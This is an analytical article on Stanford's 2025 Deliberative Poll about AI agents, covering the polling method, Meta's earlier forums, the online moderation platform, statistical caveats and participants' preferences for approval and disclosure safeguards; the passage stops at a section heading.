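# The Stanford Industry-Wide Forum: a Deliberative Poll on AI agents

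## Deliberative Polling and its earlier use by Meta

In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the Industry-Wide Forum, an online public consultation about AI agents. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India, and six companies took part: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. *People Shaping AI*, the lab's announcement of the results, defines AI agents as systems that reason, plan and act on behalf of users. For example, a chatbot can suggest hotels in Lisbon, whereas an agent can choose one, book it and pay.

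The forum was a Deliberative Poll, in which a representative sample answers the same survey before and after studying and discussing the subject. James Fishkin, the political scientist who directs the Stanford lab, devised the method in 1988. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had been running such polls with the lab since 2022.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

The procedure starts like any opinion poll, with researchers giving a questionnaire to a random sample of the population. They then invite the people sampled to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out proposals with arguments for and against each. According to Fishkin (2018), an advisory committee whose members hold different views on the issue draws up the agenda and the materials.

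At the event, the participants talk in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for experts. A panel of experts who disagree with one another, sometimes joined by politicians, answers those questions in a plenary session. At the end, the participants fill in the original questionnaire again.

Some events add a survey on arrival to isolate the effect of the weekend. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, explain that the change from the first survey to the last reflects the whole experience, including the reading and talking that people do at home once they know they are going, while the change from arrival to departure reflects only the weekend.

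The first Deliberative Poll met in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from a national British sample discussed rising crime, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell recount in *Considered Opinions*. There have been more than 150 since, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, and participants' opinions have sometimes changed substantially. At a 2007 event in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, the share of participants who thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. But the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%.

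In both a Deliberative Poll and a citizens' assembly, participants hear from experts and talk in groups. Members of an assembly normally draft a set of recommendations together and vote on them. Participants in a Deliberative Poll instead answer the final questionnaire individually, so the results show the spread of opinion, including the share of participants who hold a minority view. However, they rate proposals written by other people rather than writing their own.

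### Fishkin's case against the ordinary poll

Fishkin criticizes conventional polls for often recording opinions people have barely thought about. People have little reason to study pension reform or chatbot design when one person's view changes almost nothing, a situation social scientists call "rational ignorance." When a pollster calls, many people would rather pick an answer than admit they have none.

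McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking* describes two well-known demonstrations that survey answers don't always reflect real opinions. In the 1960s, Philip Converse of the University of Michigan found that some survey answers were close to random choices. George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati later illustrated the point with polls in which respondents readily gave their views on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist.

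*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* suggests that people are capable of thinking about policy but lack the occasion and the motive. If so, their opinions should change once they have a reason to prepare and someone to argue with. A Deliberative Poll tests whether this happens.

In Deliberative Polling, the sampling matters as much as the discussion. An open town-hall meeting may produce plenty of thought, but only from people who choose to attend. An ordinary poll gives everyone the same chance of being included but mostly records first impressions. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) present their method as a way to combine deliberation with political equality, and they report that the process neither biases nor polarizes participants.

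Most of this evidence comes from the method's own developers. Fishkin holds the trademark, and by the lab's account he has directed or advised every event. The larger claim, that the final survey shows what the whole public would think if it were better informed, also depends on the fairness of the materials and the choice of experts. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) regard Deliberative Polling as a good standard for legitimate influence on opinion, but they concede in *DeliberationBench* that nobody can select briefing information from a "view from nowhere". A committee of people who disagree reduces that problem but does not remove it.

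### What a control group adds

Participants' opinions can change between two surveys for reasons other than the discussion, such as that week's news or thinking prompted by the first questionnaire. Some Deliberative Polls therefore include a control group, whose members answer the same surveys at the same times but receive no briefing materials and do not attend any of the sessions.

Take an invented example. On a ten-point scale of support for some proposal, the people who deliberate move from 5.0 to 6.5, and the control group moves from 5.0 to 5.4. The estimated effect of deliberation is the first change minus the second:

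(6.5 − 5.0) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It rests on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is more plausible when the groups start out similar.

### The 2022 forum on the metaverse

Meta says that before it adopted Deliberative Polling, it looked at how governments had used citizens' assemblies. In 2022 it ran a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. It worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy. That November, *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (Harris, 2022) announced a much larger exercise on Stanford's model. The participants' recommendations would not bind the company, but Meta promised to publish the results and a response.

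The subject was bullying and harassment in the metaverse (the shared virtual-reality spaces Meta was then building), especially in private, members-only spaces. People choose to join these spaces and may expect privacy there, but abuse in an immersive setting can do serious harm.

The forum took place in December 2022 and was far larger than earlier Deliberative Polls, which had typically gathered a few hundred people in one place. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that over 6,300 people from 32 countries deliberated in 23 languages, while a control group of similar size only answered the surveys. Meta puts the sample at 6,488. The deliberations ran on Stanford's video platform and were moderated by software.

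Participants rated 56 proposals. Support for giving platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, and support for acting against the creators of spaces with repeated bullying rose from 57% to 67%. Harsher penalties had less support. Support for removing such spaces altogether rose from 39% to 43%, and support for banning their creators from making new ones rose from 38% to 45%. These figures compare the deliberators' views before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group, so they are stronger evidence of the deliberators' final opinions than of what changed them.

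### The 2023 forum on AI chatbots

Ovadya (2023) reported in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* that by the summer of 2023 Meta had publicly committed to a similar process for generative AI. The forum followed on the last weekend of October. It is safer to identify the forum by year than by number, because Stanford's researchers call it Meta's second Community Forum and the Behavioural Insights Team calls it the third, evidently because the team counts the climate pilot.

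The outlet Democracy Technologies, which sent an observer, described the collaboration with Meta as the first time a private company had initiated a Deliberative Poll to collect opinions relevant to its products. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics jointly with Stanford. Participants received a 50-page information pack. They spent about three hours online on each of two days, first in groups of roughly eight to twelve and then with a panel of six experts.

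*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 members of the control group completed both surveys. Participants from each country met separately and in their own language, so the forum was in effect four polls with a common agenda.

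The design is a little weaker than the textbook version. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and the company weights their answers to match the national population. Only 39% of those invited attended, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey, so the two groups had been selected differently before they were compared. Their opinions beforehand were still close in three of the countries. The groups differed significantly on three of 36 items in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. In Germany they differed on 13, although the gaps were mostly under one point on a 0–10 scale.

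The table gives four of the measured changes on that scale, where 10 means strong support.

| Proposal | Country | Deliberators | Control group | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| The same | Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.35 → 5.55 | +0.70 |
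| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | Germany | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.53 → 3.02 | −0.19 (not significant) |

The two German rows show why the control group was worth having. German deliberators turned clearly against humanlike chatbots that do not disclose what they are, and the change is highly significant in a simple before-and-after test. But the German control group, which did not deliberate, shifted most of the same distance. Among Americans, the control group's shift accounts for a bit over a third of the drop, and the rest is large enough to attribute to the event.

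Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 net effects were statistically significant: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. So deliberation changed some opinions, but on most items any effect was too small for samples of this size to detect. Chang and colleagues fairly point out that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counter-arguments is also a considered opinion. For example, American support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romance, was 7.50 before the event and 7.55 after.

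Some of the movement came from people who had started without a view. In Germany, support for letting informed users do as they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships with them, rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share answering "don't know" fell from 13% to 5%, and the group in the middle of the scale also shrank. This is roughly what one would expect if Fishkin is right that many first answers have little thought behind them.

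Participants also learned about AI. The share of Germans who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (present false information as fact) rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. In Meta's summary of the results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. He may have confused opinion change with the German knowledge gain, which was exactly 20.5 points, because the largest shifts of opinion in the national results are about 16 points.

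A later experiment offers a partial check on the American results. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 people in the United States discuss policy proposals, some of them from the 2023 forum, with one of six AI chatbots. Average opinion on the forum's proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had among the forum's participants. People who chatted with the same systems about travel showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that the 2023 shifts were noise, although the replication was unusual because participants were talking to chatbots about how chatbots should behave.

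When Meta released the results, it said it would run a similar forum in other countries. It did so in five countries in October 2024, this time asking about AI agents. Meta lists the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 as its next Community Forum, although five other companies had joined by then.

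## How the forum was organised and run

### From symposium to published results

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll on AI agents for Meta in October 2024 and began working with a wider group of companies in 2025. It opened a call for short papers on 21 April and held an invitation-only symposium on 30 July. The call, *AI Agent for Good*, described the symposium as the start of a series of efforts that would produce open reports and recommendations for the industry.

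When the lab first announced the forum, four companies had joined: Meta, Oracle, PayPal and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, advised them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's undated *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* scheduled the event for autumn 2025. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined before then, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*.

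The forum met in November 2025. It is easy to confuse with a separate deliberation on frontier AI and AI wearables, which Stanford's platform also hosted that month in the same two countries. The forum's results came out in early 2026, no later than 17 March, when Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* linked to Stanford's report.

### What the companies wanted from it

The lab said openly that the forum would benefit companies commercially by showing them what users want from AI agents, which would improve "product market fit" (how well a product meets customer demand). It also expected the forum to build trust with users and to strengthen relations between companies that might later develop common standards.

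The companies' own statements emphasised trust more. Cohere's chief technology officer, Saurabh Baji, spoke of trust in agents and stronger standards across the industry. Amanda Craig of Microsoft wanted to understand public views on how to build trustworthy systems. PayPal's Prakhar Mehrotra also mentioned responsibility and trust, but he hoped to shape "the future of agentic commerce", in which software shops and pays on people's behalf.

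These aims overlap, since a safeguard that makes people willing to let an agent spend their money serves both, but they can also diverge. Meta lists two guiding questions for the forum: how AI agents should be used, and where users see the most value in them. The second is a market-research question, and a company could answer it without learning what limits the public thinks the company should accept.

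The list of participants does not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so "industry-wide" describes the forum's aim better than its membership. The lab has not said in its announcements whether it invited them. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join a second forum in 2026.

### Who paid, and who chose the questions

Neither Stanford's announcements nor Meta's page about the forum identifies who paid for it. DoorDash said it was proud to "support and participate", which may or may not mean it gave money. The US National Science Foundation supported some of the work on the discussion platform, but it is unclear who paid for this event's recruitment, staff and payments to participants.

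It is equally unclear who wrote the questions. Stanford described the subject as questions "the AI industry is considering", which suggests that the companies had some say. Meta and Stanford had set the topics together for the 2023 forum. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Project developed a round of its Global Dialogues surveys in close partnership with the forum, and that round, which had more than a thousand respondents, contributed to the event.

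### The sample

Stanford describes the 503 participants as nationally representative samples of the United States and India. In its announcements, it has not said how many came from each country, how it recruited them or whether it paid them. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a study of three earlier polls on the same platform, reports that professional polling firms recruited the participants for those polls and that the organisers paid them a reasonable sum.

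*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), by the people who built the platform, lists every large event it has hosted. According to the paper, the forum ran in English and Hindi, with 535 people assigned to 68 small-group rooms over two sessions. The 535 is higher than the 503 in Stanford's reports, probably because those reports include only people who completed both surveys.

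The table below uses the same list to compare this forum with Meta's earlier ones. Its last two columns are calculated from the total hours participants spent in the rooms.

| Forum | People assigned to rooms | Scheduled room time per person | Average time actually spent | Average people in a room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, metaverse | 7,863 | 5 hours | 2.4 hours | 11.0 |
| 2023, AI chatbots | 1,602 | 3.8 hours | 2.0 hours | 9.9 |
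| 2024, AI agents | 911 | 3 hours | 2.0 hours | 10.4 |
| 2025, Industry-Wide Forum | 535 | 2.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 10.3 |

The Industry-Wide Forum had the most companies backing it but was the smallest and shortest of the four forums. Its participants, however, attended about two-thirds of the scheduled discussion hours (excluding plenary sessions), compared with about half in 2022 and 2023.

Because of the choice of languages, someone in India who speaks only Tamil or Bengali could not have followed the discussion, however carefully the organisers balanced the Indian sample by age or sex. Participants also needed a device, a connection and somewhere quiet to talk. Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends and training to reduce these barriers, but Stanford has not said whether it offered either for this forum.

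Stanford's announcement of the results and Meta's summary do not mention a control group either. Without one, the forum's final survey measures participants' views after deliberating, but it cannot show how much deliberating changed them.

### How precise the results can be

For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

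The margin of error for 503 people is about 4.4 percentage points either way. If each country supplied about 250 people, the margin for one country is about 6.2 points. The margin for the difference between the two countries is about 8.8 points (√(6.2² + 6.2²)), because both samples contribute error. So if 60% of Americans and 67% of Indians supported a proposal, the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

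The formula accounts only for random variation in who is selected. It assumes that everyone selected takes part, but a Deliberative Poll takes hours and many people decline. Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone note in *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* that people who accept an invitation may differ systematically from those who refuse, and that researchers still know little about who accepts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of those invited attend, and that a proposal is supported by 60% of those who attend but only 50% of those who stay away. Support among everyone invited is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54%, but the poll will show about 60%. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error but not this six-point bias. The obvious worry in a forum about AI is that people who are curious about it are more likely to attend. Weighting the sample by age, sex or education corrects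 for this only as far as those traits predict curiosity about AI.

### Briefing materials and experts

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The vetters included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital-rights group) and academics from Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, both in India. Some of them also sat on the expert panels.

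Panellists who also vetted the briefing can clear up confusion about it, but the overlap makes the vetting and the plenary session less independent as safeguards. If the briefing omits a good argument, the plenary session is the participants' best chance of hearing it, and a panellist who has already approved the briefing is less likely to raise it. How much this mattered depends on how many panellists had been vetters, which Stanford has not said.

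The Collective Intelligence Project had the most roles. It advised the companies, supplied survey findings and vetted the materials. It was a partner in the project rather than an outside auditor, though it is not a technology company and nothing suggests that it biased the briefing. Fishkin's own standard is an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue. The institutions on the list plausibly hold different views, but the lab has not said what they disagreed about or what they changed.

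### A session on the platform

The small groups talked by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which has no human moderator in the room. The description below follows Gelauff and colleagues' account of the platform's standard set-up, which organisers can change.

Participants log in and the software randomly assigns them to rooms, usually with 8 to 15 people in each. After instructions and introductions, a recorded voice announces the first proposal, and the screen shows arguments for and against it that experts have checked.

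A participant clicks a button to talk. If nobody else is speaking, the microphone opens for 45 seconds. Otherwise the person joins a queue that everyone can see. A participant can also interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem, which pauses the speaker's clock. The designers tried a queue that gave priority to people who had spoken less. It made participation slightly more equal, but they preferred a simple queue that participants could understand.

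The platform is designed to prompt quiet members privately. If someone has not spoken for about three minutes, they receive an invitation to join in, sometimes with a question about what they think of an argument the group has neglected. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone receives a prompt.

However, this feature was not working at the Industry-Wide Forum. Gelauff and colleagues disclose in an appendix that from February 2025 to February 2026, a period that includes the forum, the platform unintentionally failed to show these prompts to participants, although its logs recorded them as shown. Quiet participants therefore had the queue and the time limit to help them, but no private encouragement.

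The group largely controls the pace. Any participant can propose moving on, which starts a private vote. The proposal passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, vote in favour. When 90% of an item's time has passed, and again at 100%, the software asks whether the group is ready to move on. At 120%, the software moves on automatically, except on the last item, which ends on schedule.

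Participants spend the final 15 minutes writing questions for the experts. Each person can submit one, and the group ranks the questions by Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. The group then suggests improvements, starting with the top question, and ranks the list twice more to choose two.

This schedule leaves each participant little time to speak. Two sessions in 2.5 hours means about 75 minutes per session. After 15 minutes for questions and about five for recorded instructions, at most 55 minutes remain, or five and a half minutes per person in a group of ten. An agenda usually has three to six items, so a participant might get one or two minutes on each.

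Artificial intelligence has a fairly modest role. It transcribes speech, tracks which arguments the group has covered and flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who can watch any room unseen and remove people if necessary. The platform does not summarise the discussion or suggest a compromise, unlike the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements intended to win the whole group's approval (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

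### How well automated moderation works

The best evidence comes from randomised experiments. In Finland, researchers assigned people to meet face to face with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes this comparison, and Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. An audio-only trial in Nepal in May 2025 mostly found the same. The prompts were already missing by then, so the platform can apparently produce similar shifts without them.

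Discussions can produce similar shifts of opinion and still differ in quality. An observer from Democracy Technologies who watched several rooms at Meta's 2023 forum found that many participants did not realise they could end a turn early, so the rest of their 45 seconds passed in silence. A human moderator would have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts, and some were unsure why Meta was consulting them. The observer still found participants largely enthusiastic and saw enough substantial discussion to expect such platforms to last.

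The silence occurs across many rooms. Goyal and colleagues found that at a 2021 event with 617 American students, an average of 28.4% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal. No comparable figure is available for the Industry-Wide Forum.

Gelauff and colleagues also concede that the online format loses some of the social contact of a traditional weekend event, where participants get to know one another over coffee and meals. The designers have not managed to reproduce this online.

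### Which questions reach the experts

Two questions from every room would have given the experts up to 136 over the two sessions. A panel usually answers between 5 and 15 per session, so someone has to choose which questions to ask.

In *Question the Questions* (2025), De, Gelauff and colleagues tested how fairly moderators had done this at 12 earlier sessions, including two from Meta's 2023 forum and two from its 2024 forum on AI agents. They used a standard from voting theory called justified representation. Under this standard, if the panel answers k questions from n participants, every group of at least n/k people with a shared interest should have at least one question that serves it. With 160 participants and eight questions, for example, this applies to any such group of at least 20 people.

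The researchers scored the selection of questions by finding the largest group whose members would all have been better served by the same unasked question, then dividing that group's size by n/k. A score above 1 means the selection failed.

The moderators' selections failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst case was a session of the 2023 forum in which the panel took 11 questions and the data covered 293 participants. A group of 27 was large enough to deserve a question, but the selection's score of 2.23 implies that it missed an interest shared by about 60 people. Questions drawn at random did better, averaging 1.27 in that session.

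Questions written by a language model, GPT-4o, scored better on average than the moderator's in ten of the 12 sessions. An optimisation program that picked from participants' own questions scored between 0.24 and 0.53 throughout, partly because it was optimising the same score. The measure is also indirect, because De and colleagues, who include two researchers at Meta, inferred what participants cared about from how closely the wording of other questions resembled their own, rather than asking them.

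The platform has offered automated selection since April 2025, in time for the forum. Stanford has not said in its announcements whether the organisers used it.

### How opinions change within groups

Very different conversations can produce the same change in average opinion. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8, and later rate it 4, 6 and 7. They have moved closer together but kept their order. If they instead finish at 6, 4 and 7, the first person now rates the proposal higher than the second does, which suggests that somebody reconsidered.

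Goyal and colleagues call this reordering "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's tau. A pair of people keeps its order if the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards. Tau is the share of all pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed, so it is 1 when nobody changes places. In the second example, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

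At Meta's forums, deliberators changed places more than the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The effect was consistent but not large. In 2023 the median tau was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34% of pairs reversed with deliberation and 31% without it. Much of the reordering therefore comes from asking people the same question twice.

Deliberation did not reliably produce agreement. In 2022, opinions became more spread out on 39% of questions among deliberators, compared with 3% in the control group. In 2023, the figures were 9% and 2%.

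To see what drives these changes, the researchers used language models to code 6,232 statements from the 2021 student event. They rated each room's discussion of a proposal from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive). For each additional point on this scale, a room's average opinion shifted about 1.6 points more on a 0–10 scale. Among people who had stayed silent on the topic, the difference was about 1.2 points. The link was stronger where speakers supported their views with examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. The figures do not prove that the discussion caused the change, because the event had no control group and the briefing materials could have influenced both what people said and how they later voted.

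If discussion shifts opinions differently from room to room, the forum's final percentages are less precise than the simple margin-of-error formula implies, because the answers of ten people who heard the same conversation are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between its members' answers. With ten people per room and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1.45, and the margin of error for all 503 participants grows from 4.4 points to about 5.3.

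## What participants concluded about AI agents

Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum supported AI agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred that agents ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

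These findings come from short public summaries by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta. Both describe the direction of opinion but give no figures, and they omit the wording of the proposals, the ratings before and after deliberation, and any differences between the two countries. Meta's page links to a fuller Stanford report, while the lab refers readers to Alice Siu for a full briefing. Separate national results evidently exist, since a seminar notice in Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* listing lists some of them among the topics Siu would cover.

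Without figures, "participants supported" could mean 55% or 90%, and small differences in wording matter a good deal. Two accounts of Meta's 2024 forum on agents show this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents remembering past conversations, "especially if" there was transparency and user control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported it "as long as" these protections were in place. The lab's wording suggests that some people would accept memory without these protections, while Meta's suggests that they would not.

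The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) writes that 47.2% of US participants thought AI had positive impacts on their lives after the "2025 Industry-Wide Forum", but this figure probably comes from the separate forum about AI wearables. It appears in the lab's American report on the wearables forum, and in the introduction to the accompanying table, the lab attributes the 2025 figures to that forum.

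### Which tasks, and with what safeguards

A repetitive task can still be risky. For example, a mistake in paying the rent could leave the user overdrawn. Some medical tasks are low-risk, such as booking a dental check-up that the user can easily cancel. The public summaries do not make clear whether participants objected to the subject of a task, the size of the possible harm or the difficulty of undoing it. If a company restricted agents by subject, they could not book the check-up, although a restriction based on possible harm would allow it.

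If having final approval makes people more willing to use an agent for a financial task, at least part of their objection is to the agent acting alone. Approval can stop an unwanted payment, but by then the agent may already have read the user's medical records or passed them to another company. Privacy protections have to apply earlier, while the agent is gathering information.

It is also unclear how many participants would accept the riskier uses on these terms. The lab writes that they indicated this openness "in deliberation", which could refer to answers in the final survey or to comments in the small groups, and comments would not show how common the view was.

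### Disclosure, culture and education

Meta reports that participants consistently prioritised knowing when they are interacting with an agent. The lab mentions transparency only as a way to build trust. Neither account covers people other than the user, such as a receptionist who takes a call from someone's agent. Participants in the 2024 forum, however, found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's real-life relationships if the other person knew, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the lab's parent centre.

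Participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted the tailoring to be based on what users tell the agent, not on what it infers from their location or language. Suppose an agent is ordering food for a party in Ahmedabad, an Indian city with many vegetarians. Guessing from the address that the host wants no meat would save a question, but the agent would get the order wrong for a host who does not follow the local custom. If it asked, the host could decide which norms it should adapt to.

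Both summaries trace the call for more public education to the discussions, and both connect it with trust. The results of the wearables forum suggest, however, that people who learn more about agents will not necessarily let them do more. The share of American participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. But average support for glasses that decide for themselves what to record fell from 3.1 to 2.4 on the lab's usual 0–10 scale.

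Participants in both countries finished with a more positive view of AI in general but less support for autonomous recording. In India, the share who saw positive impacts rose from 77.7% before the event to 82.3% after it, while average support for autonomous recording fell from 5.7 to 4.4 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

### An illustration: buying health insurance

In this invented example, an American user asks an agent to compare health insurance plans, fill in the application for the best one and pay the first premium. The table applies the forum's findings to each step.

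| Step | What the findings support | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prices and terms | The agent works alone, since this is repetitive and low-risk | Whether it must check every insurer |
| Read the user's medical history | Privacy safeguards come first | Whether one permission covers all records and later uses |
| Find out whether the user wants, say, a female doctor | The agent asks and does not guess from location or language | How many questions are too many |
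| Rank the plans | The agent probably works alone, if the user makes the choice | Whether ranking is itself a high-risk task |
| Question the insurer's staff | The agent identifies itself, if the wish for disclosure extends to third parties | Whether it does extend to them |
| Fill in the form | The agent prepares a draft | Who bears the loss if an answer is wrong |
| Submit the form and pay | The user approves first | Whether one approval also covers renewals |

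The ranking step is the hardest to classify. Suppose Plan A costs $200 a month and the user pays the first $3,000 of treatment each year. Plan B costs $260 a month, but the user pays only the first $500. For someone who needs $2,500 of treatment in a year, the total costs are:

Plan A: 12 × 200 + 2,500 = $4,900

Plan B: 12 × 260 + 500 = $3,620

An agent that ranks plans by monthly price will recommend Plan A. The user sees a correct request for $200, approves it and ends up $1,280 worse off. Final approval protects users well against a wrong payment but poorly against a bad comparison, unless the agent also has to show the alternatives and explain its choice.

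By the second year, paying to renew the plan is a repetitive task, the kind participants were happy to hand over, but it is still a financial task. The user's health or the plan's terms may also have changed since the original approval.

### Which findings recur elsewhere

Three other consultations covered similar ground with different samples and methods.

| Consultation | Participants | Method |
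|---|---|---|
| 2024 Community Forum on agents | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Five separate national Deliberative Polls |
| Sixth round of Global Dialogues | More than 1,000 people in several world regions | International survey |
| 2025 forum on AI wearables | 319 people in the United States and 261 in India | Two separate national Deliberative Polls |

Chang and colleagues report that the 2024 forum also had a control group of 1,033 people. The results of the wearables forum came out in June 2026. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* rounds the two samples to 300 and 250.

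The wish for user control appears in all three. Participants in the 2024 forum, who considered 19 proposals, preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers rather than accept a default or decide only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if the user could not see what was happening.

*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that about eight in ten respondents to the Global Dialogues survey preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions. They preferred this even if asking made the agent slower. Because the question mentioned the delay, the answer is more informative than a general preference for control would be.

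However, the survey is not fully independent support for the forum's conclusions, because its findings informed the forum. The Collective Intelligence Project also describes a later round as "not a nationally representative opinion poll", so the eight-in-ten figure should not be read as a share of any country's population.

Survey respondents also cared about what happens after a mistake. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. The Industry-Wide Forum's published findings cover consent before an action but not refunds or ways to undo it. In the insurance example, a cancellation period might protect the user better than another approval screen, because the user may only notice the flaw in the cheaper-looking plan later.

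Like the forum's participants, those in 2024 preferred culturally tailored agents, wanted agents to be open about the tasks they complete, and favoured educating people about AI before they use it.

The wearables forum provides weaker evidence on cultural tailoring. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* lists a preference for tailoring among the results, along with support for agents that respond to emotional cues. But the two national reports contain no results on either subject, and both findings had already come out of the 2024 forum.

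The clearest addition in the Industry-Wide Forum is the distinction between low-risk and high-risk tasks. The 2024 forum had focused more on how agents should personalise their help and interact with users than on which jobs they should do. Participants also preferred that agents ask about norms rather than infer them, which is new in this form but resembles the earlier support for clarifying questions. The Industry-Wide Forum also included Americans, who had not taken part in the 2024 poll on agents.

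### When asking permission is not enough

The wearables forum has published detailed figures, which the Industry-Wide Forum's summaries lack. These figures complicate the finding about approval. Participants rated three proposals about what AI glasses should record, and the table shows the share in favour of each before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 52.5% → 39.4% |
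| The glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 70.1% → 76.1% |
| The user controls when the AI processes the surroundings, and it captures only on instruction | 72.5% → 85.5% | 81.0% → 81.2% |

The text of the Indian report puts support for autonomous capture after deliberation at 29.4%, but the table gives 39.4%, and only that figure adds up to 100% with the other answers. The reports compare the forum's control groups with the participants only before the event, so the changes in the table are not adjusted for any changes in the control groups.

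Even after deliberating, fewer than half of the American participants supported AI glasses that suggest an action and ask the user's permission before taking it. A large majority wanted the AI to wait for an instruction. Asking for permission may therefore satisfy fewer people than the Industry-Wide Forum's summaries imply.

The glasses and the AI insurance agent differ in important ways, though. Glasses can record bystanders, who have no approval button. The proposal also described the glasses as interrupting the user's experience, which makes asking permission sound like a nuisance. The insurance agent starts work because the user has given it a job, so it already meets part of the demand for instruction.

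The Stanford lab describes the Industry-Wide Forum's priorities as belonging to an "early phase" of agents' development, so people may relax as agents become familiar. The wearables forum explored a similar question by having participants rate the same three proposals for a future ten years away in which people commonly wear AI glasses. After deliberation, 82.6% of Americans and 79.2% of Indians supported user control in that future, almost the same as for the present, though many participants expected the technology to handle autonomy better by then. But participants were only imagining a familiar technology, and their views could differ after ten years of using one.

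### Americans and Indians on who should set the rules

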